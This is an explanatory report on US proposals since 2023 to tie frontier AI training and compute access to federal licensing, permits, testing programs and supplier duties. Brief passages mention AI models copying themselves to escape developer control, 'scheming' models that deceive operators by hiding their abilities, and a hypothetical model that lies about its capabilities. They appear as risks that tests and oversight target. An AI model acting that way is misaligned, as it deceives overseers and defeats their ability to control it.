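# US proposals to make access to frontier AI computing power depend on a federal license

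## What it would mean to tie computing power to a license

Since 2023, members of the US Congress and advocacy groups have proposed requiring companies to get federal permission before they train or release the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some proposals would also put duties on the businesses that supply the computing power, which are sellers of AI chips, companies that rent out computing capacity, and owners of data centers. The main proposals came from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. None had become law by early December 2026. The proposals differ considerably in what they would require, and the word "license" does not fit all of them.

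### How companies train a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current ability. To train one, a developer runs a program that makes predictions about a very large body of text and other data, measures the errors, slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights), and repeats these steps an enormous number of times. Each step consists of arithmetic operations. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines an operation as a single calculation on computer hardware, typically the multiplication or addition of two numbers.

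Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, measured either in total operations or in operations per second. The Romney group's bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, uses both measures. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and data centers capable of 10^20 operations per second. These figures are compute thresholds, amounts above which a rule applies. A developer can estimate the compute of a training run before it begins, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. However, a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knew of in mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

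No single chip could do that much arithmetic in a useful time, so developers link thousands of specialized chips into a cluster and house it in a data center, which supplies power and cooling. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data that the news outlet Transformer describes in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that by 2025 the leading systems had more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware and drew as much power as a medium-sized city. The record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

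Developers also use these chips for inference, or running a finished model for its users. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025. A supplier required by law to notice training therefore could not infer it from the amount of compute a customer buys alone.

### Who sells, rents and owns the chips

Nvidia is the main independent seller of AI chips. By the end of 2025 it had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing capacity), according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). AMD sells competing chips, and Amazon and Google design their own. Google holds about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes around three quarters of Google's share to its in-house chips. The other big owners rely mostly on Nvidia.

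A cloud provider rents out computing power. The bills call it an "infrastructure-as-a-service provider", meaning a business whose customers can run their own choice of software on its machines. This excludes companies that only sell access to a ready-made chatbot. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest clouds, and Oracle and the smaller firm CoreWeave also rent to AI developers. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

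Companies often train models on chips that other companies own. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of compute in use, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The ranges around these estimates are wide, and those for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap.

| Developer | Compute in use, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Whose equipment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
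| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Mostly its parent company's |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Mostly its parent company's |

A company can hold several of these positions at once. SpaceX develops models through SpaceXAI, owns the largest known AI data center (Colossus 2 in Memphis), and in 2026 began renting capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. A law aimed at cloud providers would cover nearly all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. It would also cover the capacity that Google and SpaceX rent out, but not necessarily what they use to develop their own models. Meta has no cloud division, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so the law would apply to it only when it rents extra capacity from others.

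### A license and the rules that resemble one

A license is government permission that a person or company must legally hold before starting an activity, and that the government can refuse or withdraw. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article on US proposals, describes licensing in these terms and stresses the review and deliberation that come before an agency grants a license. The applicant bears the burden of proof. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) quotes a formulation under which products and activities are unlawful until the company that wants to develop or sell them "has proven otherwise".

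A document's name is a poor guide to whether it is a license in the strict sense, meaning a permission that the agency can refuse. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the general statute on how federal agencies act, defines "license" more broadly, to include a permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter or "other form of permission". Agencies often have no power to refuse a registration, but some do. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, weighs the costs and benefits of a pesticide before it agrees to "register" the product, so this registration is a license in the strict sense.

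Suppose that an invented company, Northmere, wants to rent 50,000 chips and train a model above the legal threshold.

Under a registration rule, Northmere would file a description of the model with an agency. Guha and colleagues find that most registration proposals ask for the model's architecture, size, training process and training data, and would ban the use of unregistered models. Northmere might therefore have to file before proceeding, but the agency would only record the information, not judge whether the project should go ahead. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, treats registration of frontier models as infrastructure that a government needs to make and apply other rules.

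Notification is narrower. Northmere would tell the government about one event, such as the start of a large training run, and then carry on. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required this kind of notification.

A mandatory testing rule would require Northmere to try to provoke dangerous behavior from its own model, for instance by asking it for help with a biological weapon, and perhaps to send the results to an agency. Under that rule alone, Northmere could still release the model even after finding a serious problem and reporting it accurately.

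In a pre-release review, officials check the finished model before Northmere releases it. Northmere needs no permission to train the model, so by the time of the review it has already spent the money, and the model exists and could be stolen. This is one reason some people want to license development as well as release. They also worry about models that leak during small trials, and about models that a developer uses itself but never plans to release widely.

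The effect of a review depends partly on what happens if the reviewing office does nothing. If Northmere must wait for a yes, the review is in effect a license to release. If Northmere may go ahead unless the office acts, approval is presumed, and the burden moves from the company to the government. The Romney group's bill would let an official prohibit the release of a model after a review and would make it a crime to knowingly release a prohibited model, but it would not require a license to train one.

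In an outside audit, an independent firm would compare Northmere's practices with a standard and report what it found. The audit would be only as good as the standard, and there is little agreement on standards for AI. New York City twice delayed enforcing its law on bias audits for hiring software because it received so many comments and requests for clarification. An auditor can only report, so stopping Northmere would take a separate legal power.

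With a true license for training, Northmere would apply by submitting its security and testing plans, then wait for a decision before starting the run. The agency could refuse, attach conditions, or grant the license and withdraw it during the run. Vaccine makers already go through a similar process. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews their studies and draft labels, and in some cases inspects the manufacturer, before they may sell a vaccine.

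Real statutes mix these tools. Every maker of medical devices must register with the FDA, and some of the riskier devices also need its approval before sale. A license can also cover a whole company instead of a particular model, as in a 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would have licensed dominant online platforms. Guha and colleagues point out that even a disclosure duty can limit entry much as a license would, if it is so expensive that only a few companies can comply.

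### Four duties for a compute supplier

The rules so far all apply to Northmere. Congress could also put duties on whoever supplies Northmere's chips, much as governments require banks to identify their customers and airlines to check passengers and deny boarding to some. Heim and colleagues favor such a role for compute providers and discuss a range of tasks, including cybersecurity. Four duties matter for licensing, and a law could impose any of them without the others.

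The mildest duty is a know-your-customer rule, which requires a supplier to establish who a customer is and keep a record of it. Under the Romney group's bill, the record would include the customer's name and internet address, the place where the customer will use the product, and the people who ultimately own the business. The bill would apply this rule only to foreign customers, so if Northmere were American, its cloud provider would have nothing to record. The duty is not technically demanding, because cloud companies already keep much of this information for billing.

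A supplier might also have to report a customer if something looks suspicious or if the customer starts a very large training run. Heim and colleagues think that cloud providers can probably recognize large-scale training and estimate the number of operations without access to a customer's code or data. Without that access, providers cannot currently confirm which data a customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. After a report, Northmere's chips would keep running while officials decided what to do.

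The duty to refuse goes further, because Northmere's cloud provider would have to see its license before making the 50,000 chips available, and would itself break the law if it served an unlicensed customer. Providers can refuse easily, since they control access to their machines and routinely close accounts, but working out who needs a license is harder. Northmere could split its work among several providers so that none of them saw a run above the threshold, which is why Heim and colleagues argue for standardized reporting across providers.

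Last, a supplier might have to stop a job that is already running, say because the agency has withdrawn Northmere's license or discovered that the application was false. The supplier can easily cut off a whole account, but it cannot currently pick out one forbidden model among a customer's other work without looking at the customer's code or data. A cloud provider can switch off its machines at any time, while a chip seller ordinarily loses control of a chip on delivery, so its main chance to enforce the rules is at the sale.

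### When a proposal ties compute to a license

A proposal ties computing power to a license only if the developer needs government permission and the supplier must refuse a developer who lacks it. A proposal can meet one condition but not the other.

If a law required Northmere to hold a license but gave its cloud provider no duties, Northmere would break the law by training without one, but the provider could legally rent it the chips, and officials might learn of the run only after it had finished. A law could instead make the provider refuse service until Northmere proved it had notified the government, a possibility Heim and colleagues mention. This would create a checkpoint, but Northmere could pass it by sending a form, since no official would have to approve the project. Know-your-customer and reporting rules alone do not require developers to hold a license or providers to refuse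 service to those without one. The Romney group's bill regulates both developers and suppliers, but it does not tie compute to a license because it includes no license to train and no duty to refuse service.

The second half of the test works poorly when the developer and the supplier are the same company. Heim and colleagues want their scheme to cover internal use, so that a technology company cannot escape it by saying it is not a customer. But a company that must deny itself computing power is a weak check on its own plans. Congress could instead put the duty on chip sellers, which would involve an outside party when the chips are bought. That would work better for Meta, which depends mainly on Nvidia, than for Google, which designs most of its own chips.

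### From an outline to a law

Some of the proposals are also closer to becoming law than others. A framework is a published outline of a future law, but it has no legal text, so Congress cannot vote on it. The 2023 Blumenthal-Hawley framework was a five-part outline, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted news reports that a bill would follow. Model legislation is a full legal draft that an outside group writes in the hope that a member of Congress will adopt it. Until a member does, it has no official standing either.

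An introduced bill is one that a member of Congress has formally submitted. It receives a number and goes to a committee, and most bills never leave committee. To become law, it must pass the House and the Senate in identical form, and then either the president must sign it or both chambers must override a veto.

A bill that has not become law by the end of a two-year Congress dies, and its supporters have to introduce it again. Romney and his colleagues introduced their bill on December 19, 2024, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It died when that Congress ended fifteen days later. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

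## A license for developers: the Blumenthal-Hawley proposals of 2023 and 2025

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework in 2023 that called for a licensing agency for frontier models. Their 2025 bill would instead require developers of these models to take part in a government testing program. Neither proposal would put duties on compute suppliers, although Microsoft, one of the largest, had proposed several such duties in May 2023.

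### Altman's testimony

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired and on which Hawley was the senior Republican. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where building a reactor requires a license, and proposed an agency that could grant and revoke AI developers' licenses. Altman agreed. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific rules, Altman proposed such an agency, safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, and audits by independent experts. The tests would check, for example, whether a model could copy itself and escape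 its developer's control.

This would be a license in the strict sense, and would apply to development as well as release. Altman wanted it because of future models rather than those of 2023. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the need would come as companies approached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line. Altman answered that a compute threshold would be easiest but would have to change over time, and might have to fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a list of dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He thought such a list would be harder to write but more accurate. It would also suit a license to release better than a license to train, since a model must be finished before it can be tested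 for these abilities.

The other two witnesses disagreed about the agency. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted one modeled on the FDA. Developers would have to show that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM thought that existing regulators should set rules for particular uses of AI, but when Graham pressed her, she conceded that some AI tools might need a license. Marcus also warned that heavy rules could shut out small companies, a common objection to licensing.

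Altman mentioned compute suppliers only as a source of American influence abroad, telling Senator Dick Durbin that the chip supply chain and the small number of competitive chips gave the United States a way to set international standards. He did not suggest in that exchange that chip sellers should check whether buyers had a license.

Blumenthal was more cautious about a new agency than some of his colleagues. Drawing on his years as a prosecutor and Connecticut's attorney general, he said Congress could create ten agencies, but the companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. He added that one could think of five failures for every regulatory success.

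### What Microsoft asked of compute suppliers

Nine days later Microsoft published a much more detailed plan. In *Governing AI*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), endorsed Altman's call for licensing and argued that to enforce it, regulators would have to regulate the data centers where developers build and run their models, as well as watch the developers. He called these data centers "an effective control point". Microsoft had built a supercomputer in Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips, exclusively for OpenAI's use.

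The plan has two licenses. A developer would need one of them to develop or deploy a "highly capable" model. Smith expected its conditions to include advance notice of large training runs, a risk assessment, testing by inside and outside experts, and monitoring after release. He considered compute an imperfect measure of what a model can do, but accepted a compute threshold as a start, as long as the government soon replaced it with one based on capabilities.

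The operator of an AI data center would need a separate license. To get it, the operator would have to meet standards of cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and possibly show that it complied with export controls. After that it would have continuing duties, some of which Smith stated firmly and others only as ideas:

- It would protect the models in its buildings from attackers, and would probably exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator.
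- It would identify the customers using a model "in certain instances", such as sensitive uses. Smith left open whether the operator, the developer or someone else should collect and keep the data.
- It might have to report any use of compute that looked like a large training run, so that the regulator could investigate. Smith called this "one possible approach".
- It could help to enforce export controls.
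- It would need a way to intervene if an AI system running critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid, went wrong and the system's own safeguards failed.

The last of these duties is the closest Smith came to requiring a supplier to stop a computing job. It covers finished systems that control infrastructure, which he wanted operators to run only in licensed data centers. It would not require a cloud provider to halt a training run because the developer had lost its license.

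The plan also doesn't explicitly require data-center operators to refuse unlicensed developers. Smith wrote that operators' customer checks "can help regulators get comfortable" that developers hold the right licenses, which makes the checks a source of evidence. He did spell out an obligation for developers, who would have to "know the cloud", meaning use only a licensed data center. The invented company Northmere would therefore need both its own license and a licensed provider. A provider that rented chips to an unlicensed Northmere might be putting its own license at risk, but the plan doesn't establish that. The plan comes close to tying compute to a license, and one added sentence requiring operators to refuse would have done so.

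It is also unclear whether a data center used only for training would need a license. In one passage Smith applied the requirement to data centers used for "the testing or deployment" of powerful models, but his diagram of the scheme refers to "training and deployment", and his general argument clearly covers training too. Congress would have to specify which uses require a license, because a developer can train a model in one data center and release it from another.

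Microsoft was asking the government to license a business that Microsoft and a few competitors already dominated. Smith argued that developers would still have several licensed vendors to choose from, and that a developer could build its own data center if it met the standards. Under the second option, some companies would check their own licenses.

### The September 2023 framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on September 8, 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington. The whole text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), consists of five paragraphs. Licensing takes up the first, and the other four cover a good deal of ground beyond frontier models:

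- **Liability.** The oversight body and injured people could both take AI companies to court. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from suits over what their users post, does not apply to AI. It would also directly prohibit some harms, including sexual deepfakes of real people and election interference.
- **National security.** The government would use export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models, hardware and related equipment to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that grossly violate human rights.
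- **Transparency.** Developers would disclose essential facts about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety. Users would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and providers would have to mark AI-generated deepfakes. The oversight body would keep a public database of models and of serious incidents.
- **Consumers and children.** Companies that use AI in high-risk decisions would have to tell the people affected, who could ask for a human to review the result. Consumers would control how AI systems use their personal data, and generative AI involving children would face strict limits.

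The consumer part calls its notices and reviews "safety brakes", a phrase Smith had used for the means of shutting down an AI system that controls infrastructure. The framework does not include Microsoft's idea of licensing data centers. Smith still called the framework "a strong and positive step", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023).

The licensing paragraph covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" (its example is GPT-4) and companies that develop models for high-risk situations (its example is facial recognition). A facial recognition system can be small and cheap to train, so a company in the second group would need a license however little compute it used. The scheme is therefore much broader than a license for frontier models, and an agency would have to process many more applications.

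An applicant would have to register information about its models with an independent oversight body and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance, and reporting of adverse incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants and would cooperate with other enforcers. The senators suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules as well. The body would also track the technology and its economic effects, including those on jobs, and its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules.

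The paragraph uses "register" and "license" almost interchangeably, which leaves some doubt about how strong the requirement is. However, the framework makes the license conditional on the four programs, and that condition would mean little if the agency could not refuse a company that failed to meet it. The best reading is that the senators wanted a true license, though they never spelled out a power to refuse or withdraw one. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) also described the proposal as restricting work on models like GPT-4 to licensed companies. WIRED reported that an independent third party would audit the models, but the framework's text gives the audit power to the oversight body.

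### What the framework left open

The framework has no compute threshold or other test for which general-purpose models are "sophisticated". It gives GPT-4 as an example, but developers cannot tell from that whether a somewhat smaller model counts. GPT-4 was among the strongest models in the world in September 2023, and many later models have surpassed it. The Center for AI Policy, which supported the framework, said a bill would need specific criteria. It recommended adjusting for algorithmic progress, so that the criteria would reflect the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute and not just the number of operations. It also wanted a fast track for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those for forecasting demand or detecting fraud.

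The senators also did not say when a company would need its license. If Northmere needed one only before releasing a model, the scheme would be closer to a pre-release review than to a license for training. The requirement to maintain a testing program "pre-deployment" doesn't settle this, since a company could set up such a program before it trained anything. All four programs belong to the company rather than to a particular model, which suggests that Northmere might train several models under one license. The senators did not specify whether each new model would need a separate decision.

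More basically, CSET argued that the government has to define safety, responsibility and the harms it wants AI developers to prevent before an agency can license them. Anna Lenhart, a former leader of an AI ethics initiative at IBM, welcomed the framework but told WIRED that she was unsure how one body could hold enough expertise to oversee AI in cars, health care and housing. Her doubt applies mainly to the high-risk uses. An agency that licensed only frontier models would need fewer kinds of specialist, though it would still have to compete with AI companies for them.

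Hardware appears only in the framework's national security paragraph, as something to keep from foreign adversaries. A cloud provider would not have to identify Northmere, report its training run or check its license, and Nvidia could sell chips to any American buyer without asking what they were for. The framework therefore proposed a license for developers without using compute to enforce it. The Center for AI Policy suggested one way to do so, which was to have parties trading high-end AI chips report each transfer of ownership. The government could then keep a registry and know who was able to train powerful models.

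Blumenthal said he hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023. He and Hawley introduced their bill on frontier models almost two years after that date, and it did not provide for a licensing agency.

By then the companies had changed their position too. On May 8, 2025, Altman testified again, before the Senate Commerce Committee, and Fortune (2025) reported that he warned against ill-considered rules that would slow American AI. He called a requirement for government approval before release "disastrous", according to a summary of the hearing in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Smith sat on the same panel, as did the chief executives of the chip seller AMD and the cloud provider CoreWeave. Cristiano Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described all four as urging a hands-off approach.

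### The 2025 bill: testing by the Energy Department

Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025, with Blumenthal as a cosponsor. It would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy, which also oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. The department would have 90 days to set up the program, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

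The bill covers any AI system that a developer trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number as in the Romney group's bill. This test is far narrower and clearer than the framework's, and it leaves out facial recognition and most other high-risk uses. It is also hard to change, because the secretary of energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution of Congress approving it became law. If more efficient algorithms allowed a developer to build an equally dangerous model with half the compute, the model could fall outside the program until Congress acted. Altman had warned Ossoff about this problem in 2023.

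The bill defines "developer" broadly. The term includes anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a covered system for use in commerce, so it could apply to a company that heavily altered another company's model. It also includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run. A developer might therefore have duties before its model is finished, even though the bill defines a covered system as one that "was trained" above the threshold. Whether those duties applied would presumably depend on the company's plans, but this could be disputed for runs that stop early.

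Every covered developer would have to take part in the program and, on request, give the department whatever it needed to carry the program out. That could include the model's code, training data and weights. The weights are the most sensitive of these because anyone who has them can run the model.

The department would then test for "adverse AI incidents". These include the risk that a foreign adversary could turn a model into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its operators, for instance by hiding its abilities. They also include serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets, which is much harder to measure in laboratory tests. The testers would use techniques at least as strong as those real attackers use to get around a model's safeguards, and some of the testing would be classified.

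Some of the bill's definitions are loose enough to cover ordinary faults. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that answered in English when its user had asked for Spanish would qualify. This does limited harm in the bill itself, because a bad test result has no automatic legal effect. It would matter much more if Congress later made the same definitions the standard for granting a license.

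No company could deploy a covered system unless it took part in the program and supplied the requested material. "Deploy" means to release, sell or otherwise give access to the system outside the developer's custody, including by publishing an open-source model. A company that used its model only on its own premises would not break this ban, but it would still have to join the program.

The fine for breaking either rule is at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no maximum. A developer that refused to join would owe it even if it never released anything. At the minimum rate, a year of fines would total $365 million, which is small compared with the billions of dollars that a leading AI cluster costs.

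### Whether the 2025 bill is a license under another name

Suppose Northmere plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It can start without permission. It joins the program, answers the department's questions and later hands over the finished weights. The testers find that the model will help a skilled user attack a power grid, and that it sometimes lies to its operators about what it can do. Under the bill, the department must give Northmere a formal report on these risks and develop recommendations for containing them, but Northmere does not have to follow the recommendations. Northmere may release the model because it has taken part and supplied what the department asked for.

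If Northmere had instead withheld its weights, it could not lawfully have released even a harmless model. Permission to release a model depends on the company's cooperation, not on how dangerous the model turns out to be. The bill gives no official the power to refuse release on safety grounds, so it is a mandatory testing rule rather than a license in the strict sense. The government does the testing, and a ban on release enforces the rule.

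The bill could arguably still give officials something close to a veto, even without an explicit power to refuse. It doesn't define "participate", give the department a deadline for finishing its tests, or provide a certificate of compliance. On one reading, Northmere may release its model as soon as it has enrolled and answered the first requests. On a stricter reading, a company hasn't finished participating until the tests are over, so releasing the model earlier would break the law. If a court accepted the stricter reading, officials could delay a release for months by testing slowly or asking for more data. The department could request only material that was "necessary to carry out the program", which gives companies some protection, but a company that disputed a request would risk a daily fine while it waited for an answer.

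Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) took a middle position soon after the bill appeared. It noted that the Energy Department would have no authority to regulate developers, but argued that compulsory disclosure with a penalty amounts to "a de facto regulatory scheme". It also predicted that the program was certain to grow into active regulation. The description is fair, since a company that must surrender its weights on request is plainly under some government control. The prediction is about what Congress will do, and the seven-year limit counts against it, although the bill also requires the department to prepare for something permanent.

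The same review pointed out that the bill provides no new money. The Energy Department would have to use its existing budget to build a testing program for the world's most advanced models within 90 days. Blumenthal himself had warned in 2023 that companies would outmatch an agency without resources.

### Licensing and compute in the plan for permanent oversight

S. 2938 leaves licensing for later. Within 360 days of the bill's becoming law, the secretary of energy would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it at least once a year. The plan would have to recommend standards, "certification procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures", based on the test results. Read literally, the secretary would have to recommend some form of licensing even if the tests found little to worry about. The list could also be read more loosely,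 as naming the kinds of tools to consider. Either way, developers would not need a license until Congress passed another law.

In the plan, the secretary would also have to outline proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware use, computing inputs and cloud deployments. Officials would base these proposals on the relationship they had observed between compute and the models' capabilities. The bill does not specify who would do the monitoring. Chip sellers might build reporting functions into their products, or cloud providers might send usage figures to the government. The two approaches would differ a lot in cost and in the privacy questions they raise.

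This is the only place where either of the senators' proposals points toward domestic duties for compute suppliers, and it concerns monitoring, not refusing service. If Congress adopted everything the plan must contain, Northmere might need a license, and officials might see its training run on a monitoring system within hours. But its cloud provider could still rent it the chips without asking for the license, unless Congress also required providers to refuse unlicensed developers.

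The department would also have to help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach "artificial superintelligence", which the bill describes as AI that matches or exceeds people in most tasks, works autonomously for long periods, and could change itself in ways that escape human control. If that seemed likely, the department would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". Officials would thus have to study whether the government should take over the industry, even though the bill gives them no power to block the release of a model. This is consistent with the bill's stated purpose of gathering evidence before Congress decides how to regulate. The weakness of this approach is that developers could keep releasing models during the first year of testing and for however long Congress took afterward.

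S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day Hawley introduced it. The bill-tracking site LegisLetter showed no further action by mid-2026 and listed two cosponsors, a Democrat from Connecticut and a Republican from Tennessee.

### Senator Blackburn's 2026 draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has since included the testing program in a much larger draft bill. It is called *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act*, and the initials spell "TRUMP AMERICA AI". The 2026 draft leaves the bill number and committee blank. Its 17 titles cover subjects including children's online safety, copyright, layoffs caused by AI, and the use of people's voices and likenesses.

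Title VI, "Risk-based framework for AI systems", has three sections, covering definitions, an "obligation to participate" with penalties, and an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program". The three operative sections of S. 2938 have the same headings in the same order. The only title whose heading mentions data centers is about protecting consumers from infrastructure costs.

Unlike S. 2938, Blackburn's draft combines the program with a section on preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. The draft's name refers to ending "regulatory interstate chaos".

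## A permit backed by a register of chips: the Center for AI Policy's model law

In 2023 the Center for AI Policy asked Blumenthal and Hawley for clearer criteria and a registry of chip owners. In March 2024 it published the *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a complete draft law that included both. Developers of the most powerful models would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, the weights and the release, and anyone who bought or sold an advanced AI chip would have to file a form for a federal register. No member of Congress introduced the draft.

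In the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), the center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that private companies lack the incentives to fully address AI's risks, and that the government must be ready to step in quickly in an emergency. The center's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) linked the draft to an action plan by Gladstone AI, which the State Department had commissioned to study the dangers of advanced AI. Gladstone had contacted more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI developers for the 284-page plan. The center presented its draft as the counterpart of the plan's "Line of Effort 4". It called the plan thoughtful but did not endorse every suggestion.

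### Four tiers of concern

The draft would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an administrator appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Its senior officials could not own stock in AI companies or have worked for a frontier developer in the previous three years. To compete for specialists, the agency could hire faster than usual and pay 150% of normal base salaries for many jobs.

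AI systems would fall into four tiers. Tier 1 ("low-concern") would initially consist of models trained with fewer than 10^24 operations, and their developers would have no duties. Tier 2 ("medium-concern") would start at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill. This tier is meant for systems with a small chance of acquiring a dangerous ability, such as speeding up the development of biological weapons. Tier 3 ("high-concern") would cover systems that already have such an ability and those at or very near the frontier, whose dangers nobody fully understands yet.

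The draft leaves the agency to define Tier 4, for "extremely high-concern" systems, within 12 months and to set the conditions for releasing such systems within 30 months. The agency would have to consider, for example, whether the developer had mathematical proof that the system would reliably behave as intended, and whether the system was inherently unable to copy itself or help with weapons of mass destruction. No developer has such a proof for a frontier model, so Tier 4 would probably amount to a ban for some time.

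Suppose a company called Northmere plans to train a Tier 2 model. It would first file a plan with the agency, giving its name, the most compute it will use, the model's purpose, and the place of training, including any cloud service. Because this is a registration rule, Northmere could start training without waiting for an answer. It would have to test the model every month during training. If the model scored 80% on any of a list of benchmarks (standard tests of ability), Northmere would have to stop and report it, because the model would then belong in Tier 3 and need a permit.

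This is a sensible answer to the problem Altman raised with Senator Ossoff in 2023, that compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Under the draft, compute determines who has to test, and the test results help determine who needs a permit. The details are weaker. The plan Northmere files before training is supposed to include the model's final benchmark scores, which do not exist yet. The Tier 2 threshold is also very low, at about 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4, so many companies far behind the frontier would have to test every month.

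### How a developer would get a permit

A Tier 3 project needs four kinds of permit, and each one covers a single thing:

| Permit | What it covers | Main points the agency would score |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One specific collection of machines | Identity checks and controls on customers, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
| Training | One system, with the features named in the application | The highest intended capabilities and why they are safe, a theory predicting how they will develop, a plan for surprises, a compute budget and schedule, measures to keep the model from escaping |
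| Model weights | One set of weights | Knowledge of customers' real identities, protection against theft, limiting access to people with the right permits, the danger of the weights themselves |
| Deployment | The final version of a model, for a specific set of users | Evidence that the model behaves as intended, ways to trace its use and shut it down, protection against risky modifications, the risk that it could spread by itself or help with weapons or hacking |

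Northmere would have to apply again if it added a feature that its training permit did not mention, or if the hardware, the model or the group of users changed substantially. It is unclear how small an addition would count as a feature. Under a strict reading, ordinary product development could require repeated applications.

Systems that existed when the law took effect would be exempt, and specialized products could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The draft's examples of such products include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. The agency would charge application fees of an unspecified amount, except for research, open-source and fast-track projects.

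The draft also sets no passing score. The agency would write the scoring rules and update them at least once a year. It could make a permit conditional on outside audits, limits on compute, liability insurance, or penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into the company's systems. If it did not require one of the listed precautions, it would have to explain why. It would also score the applicant's resources, reputation, and record of forecasting what its models could do.

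Three human officials called "AI judges" would decide on Northmere's application with the help of private technical evaluators. The agency would choose the judges at random and have 60 days to evaluate the application, though the draft allows for the possibility that it lacks the staff to finish in time. The judges could approve the application, reject it, ask for revisions or attach conditions. Northmere could appeal first to a permanent board, which could reconsider the whole case, and then to the courts. The draft also gives a second official in the agency legal standing to challenge the administrator for not being cautious enough.

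These rules make the permit a license in the strict sense. A person who trained a model after a refusal, lied on an application, or knowingly broke a permit's conditions would commit a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. But using or improving a frontier model without applying would be only a misdemeanor, with a sentence of six months to a year. A company that expected a refusal would therefore face a lower penalty if it went ahead without applying, which is a serious drafting mistake but easy to fix.

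### The chip register

The hardware section would have the agency track high-performance AI hardware in a national register. In mid-2024, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that anyone who bought, sold, gave away, received, traded or transported even one covered chip without the required form would commit a crime. People would therefore have to report each transaction instead of reporting monthly or yearly, and the buyer and the seller would both be liable if the form was missing.

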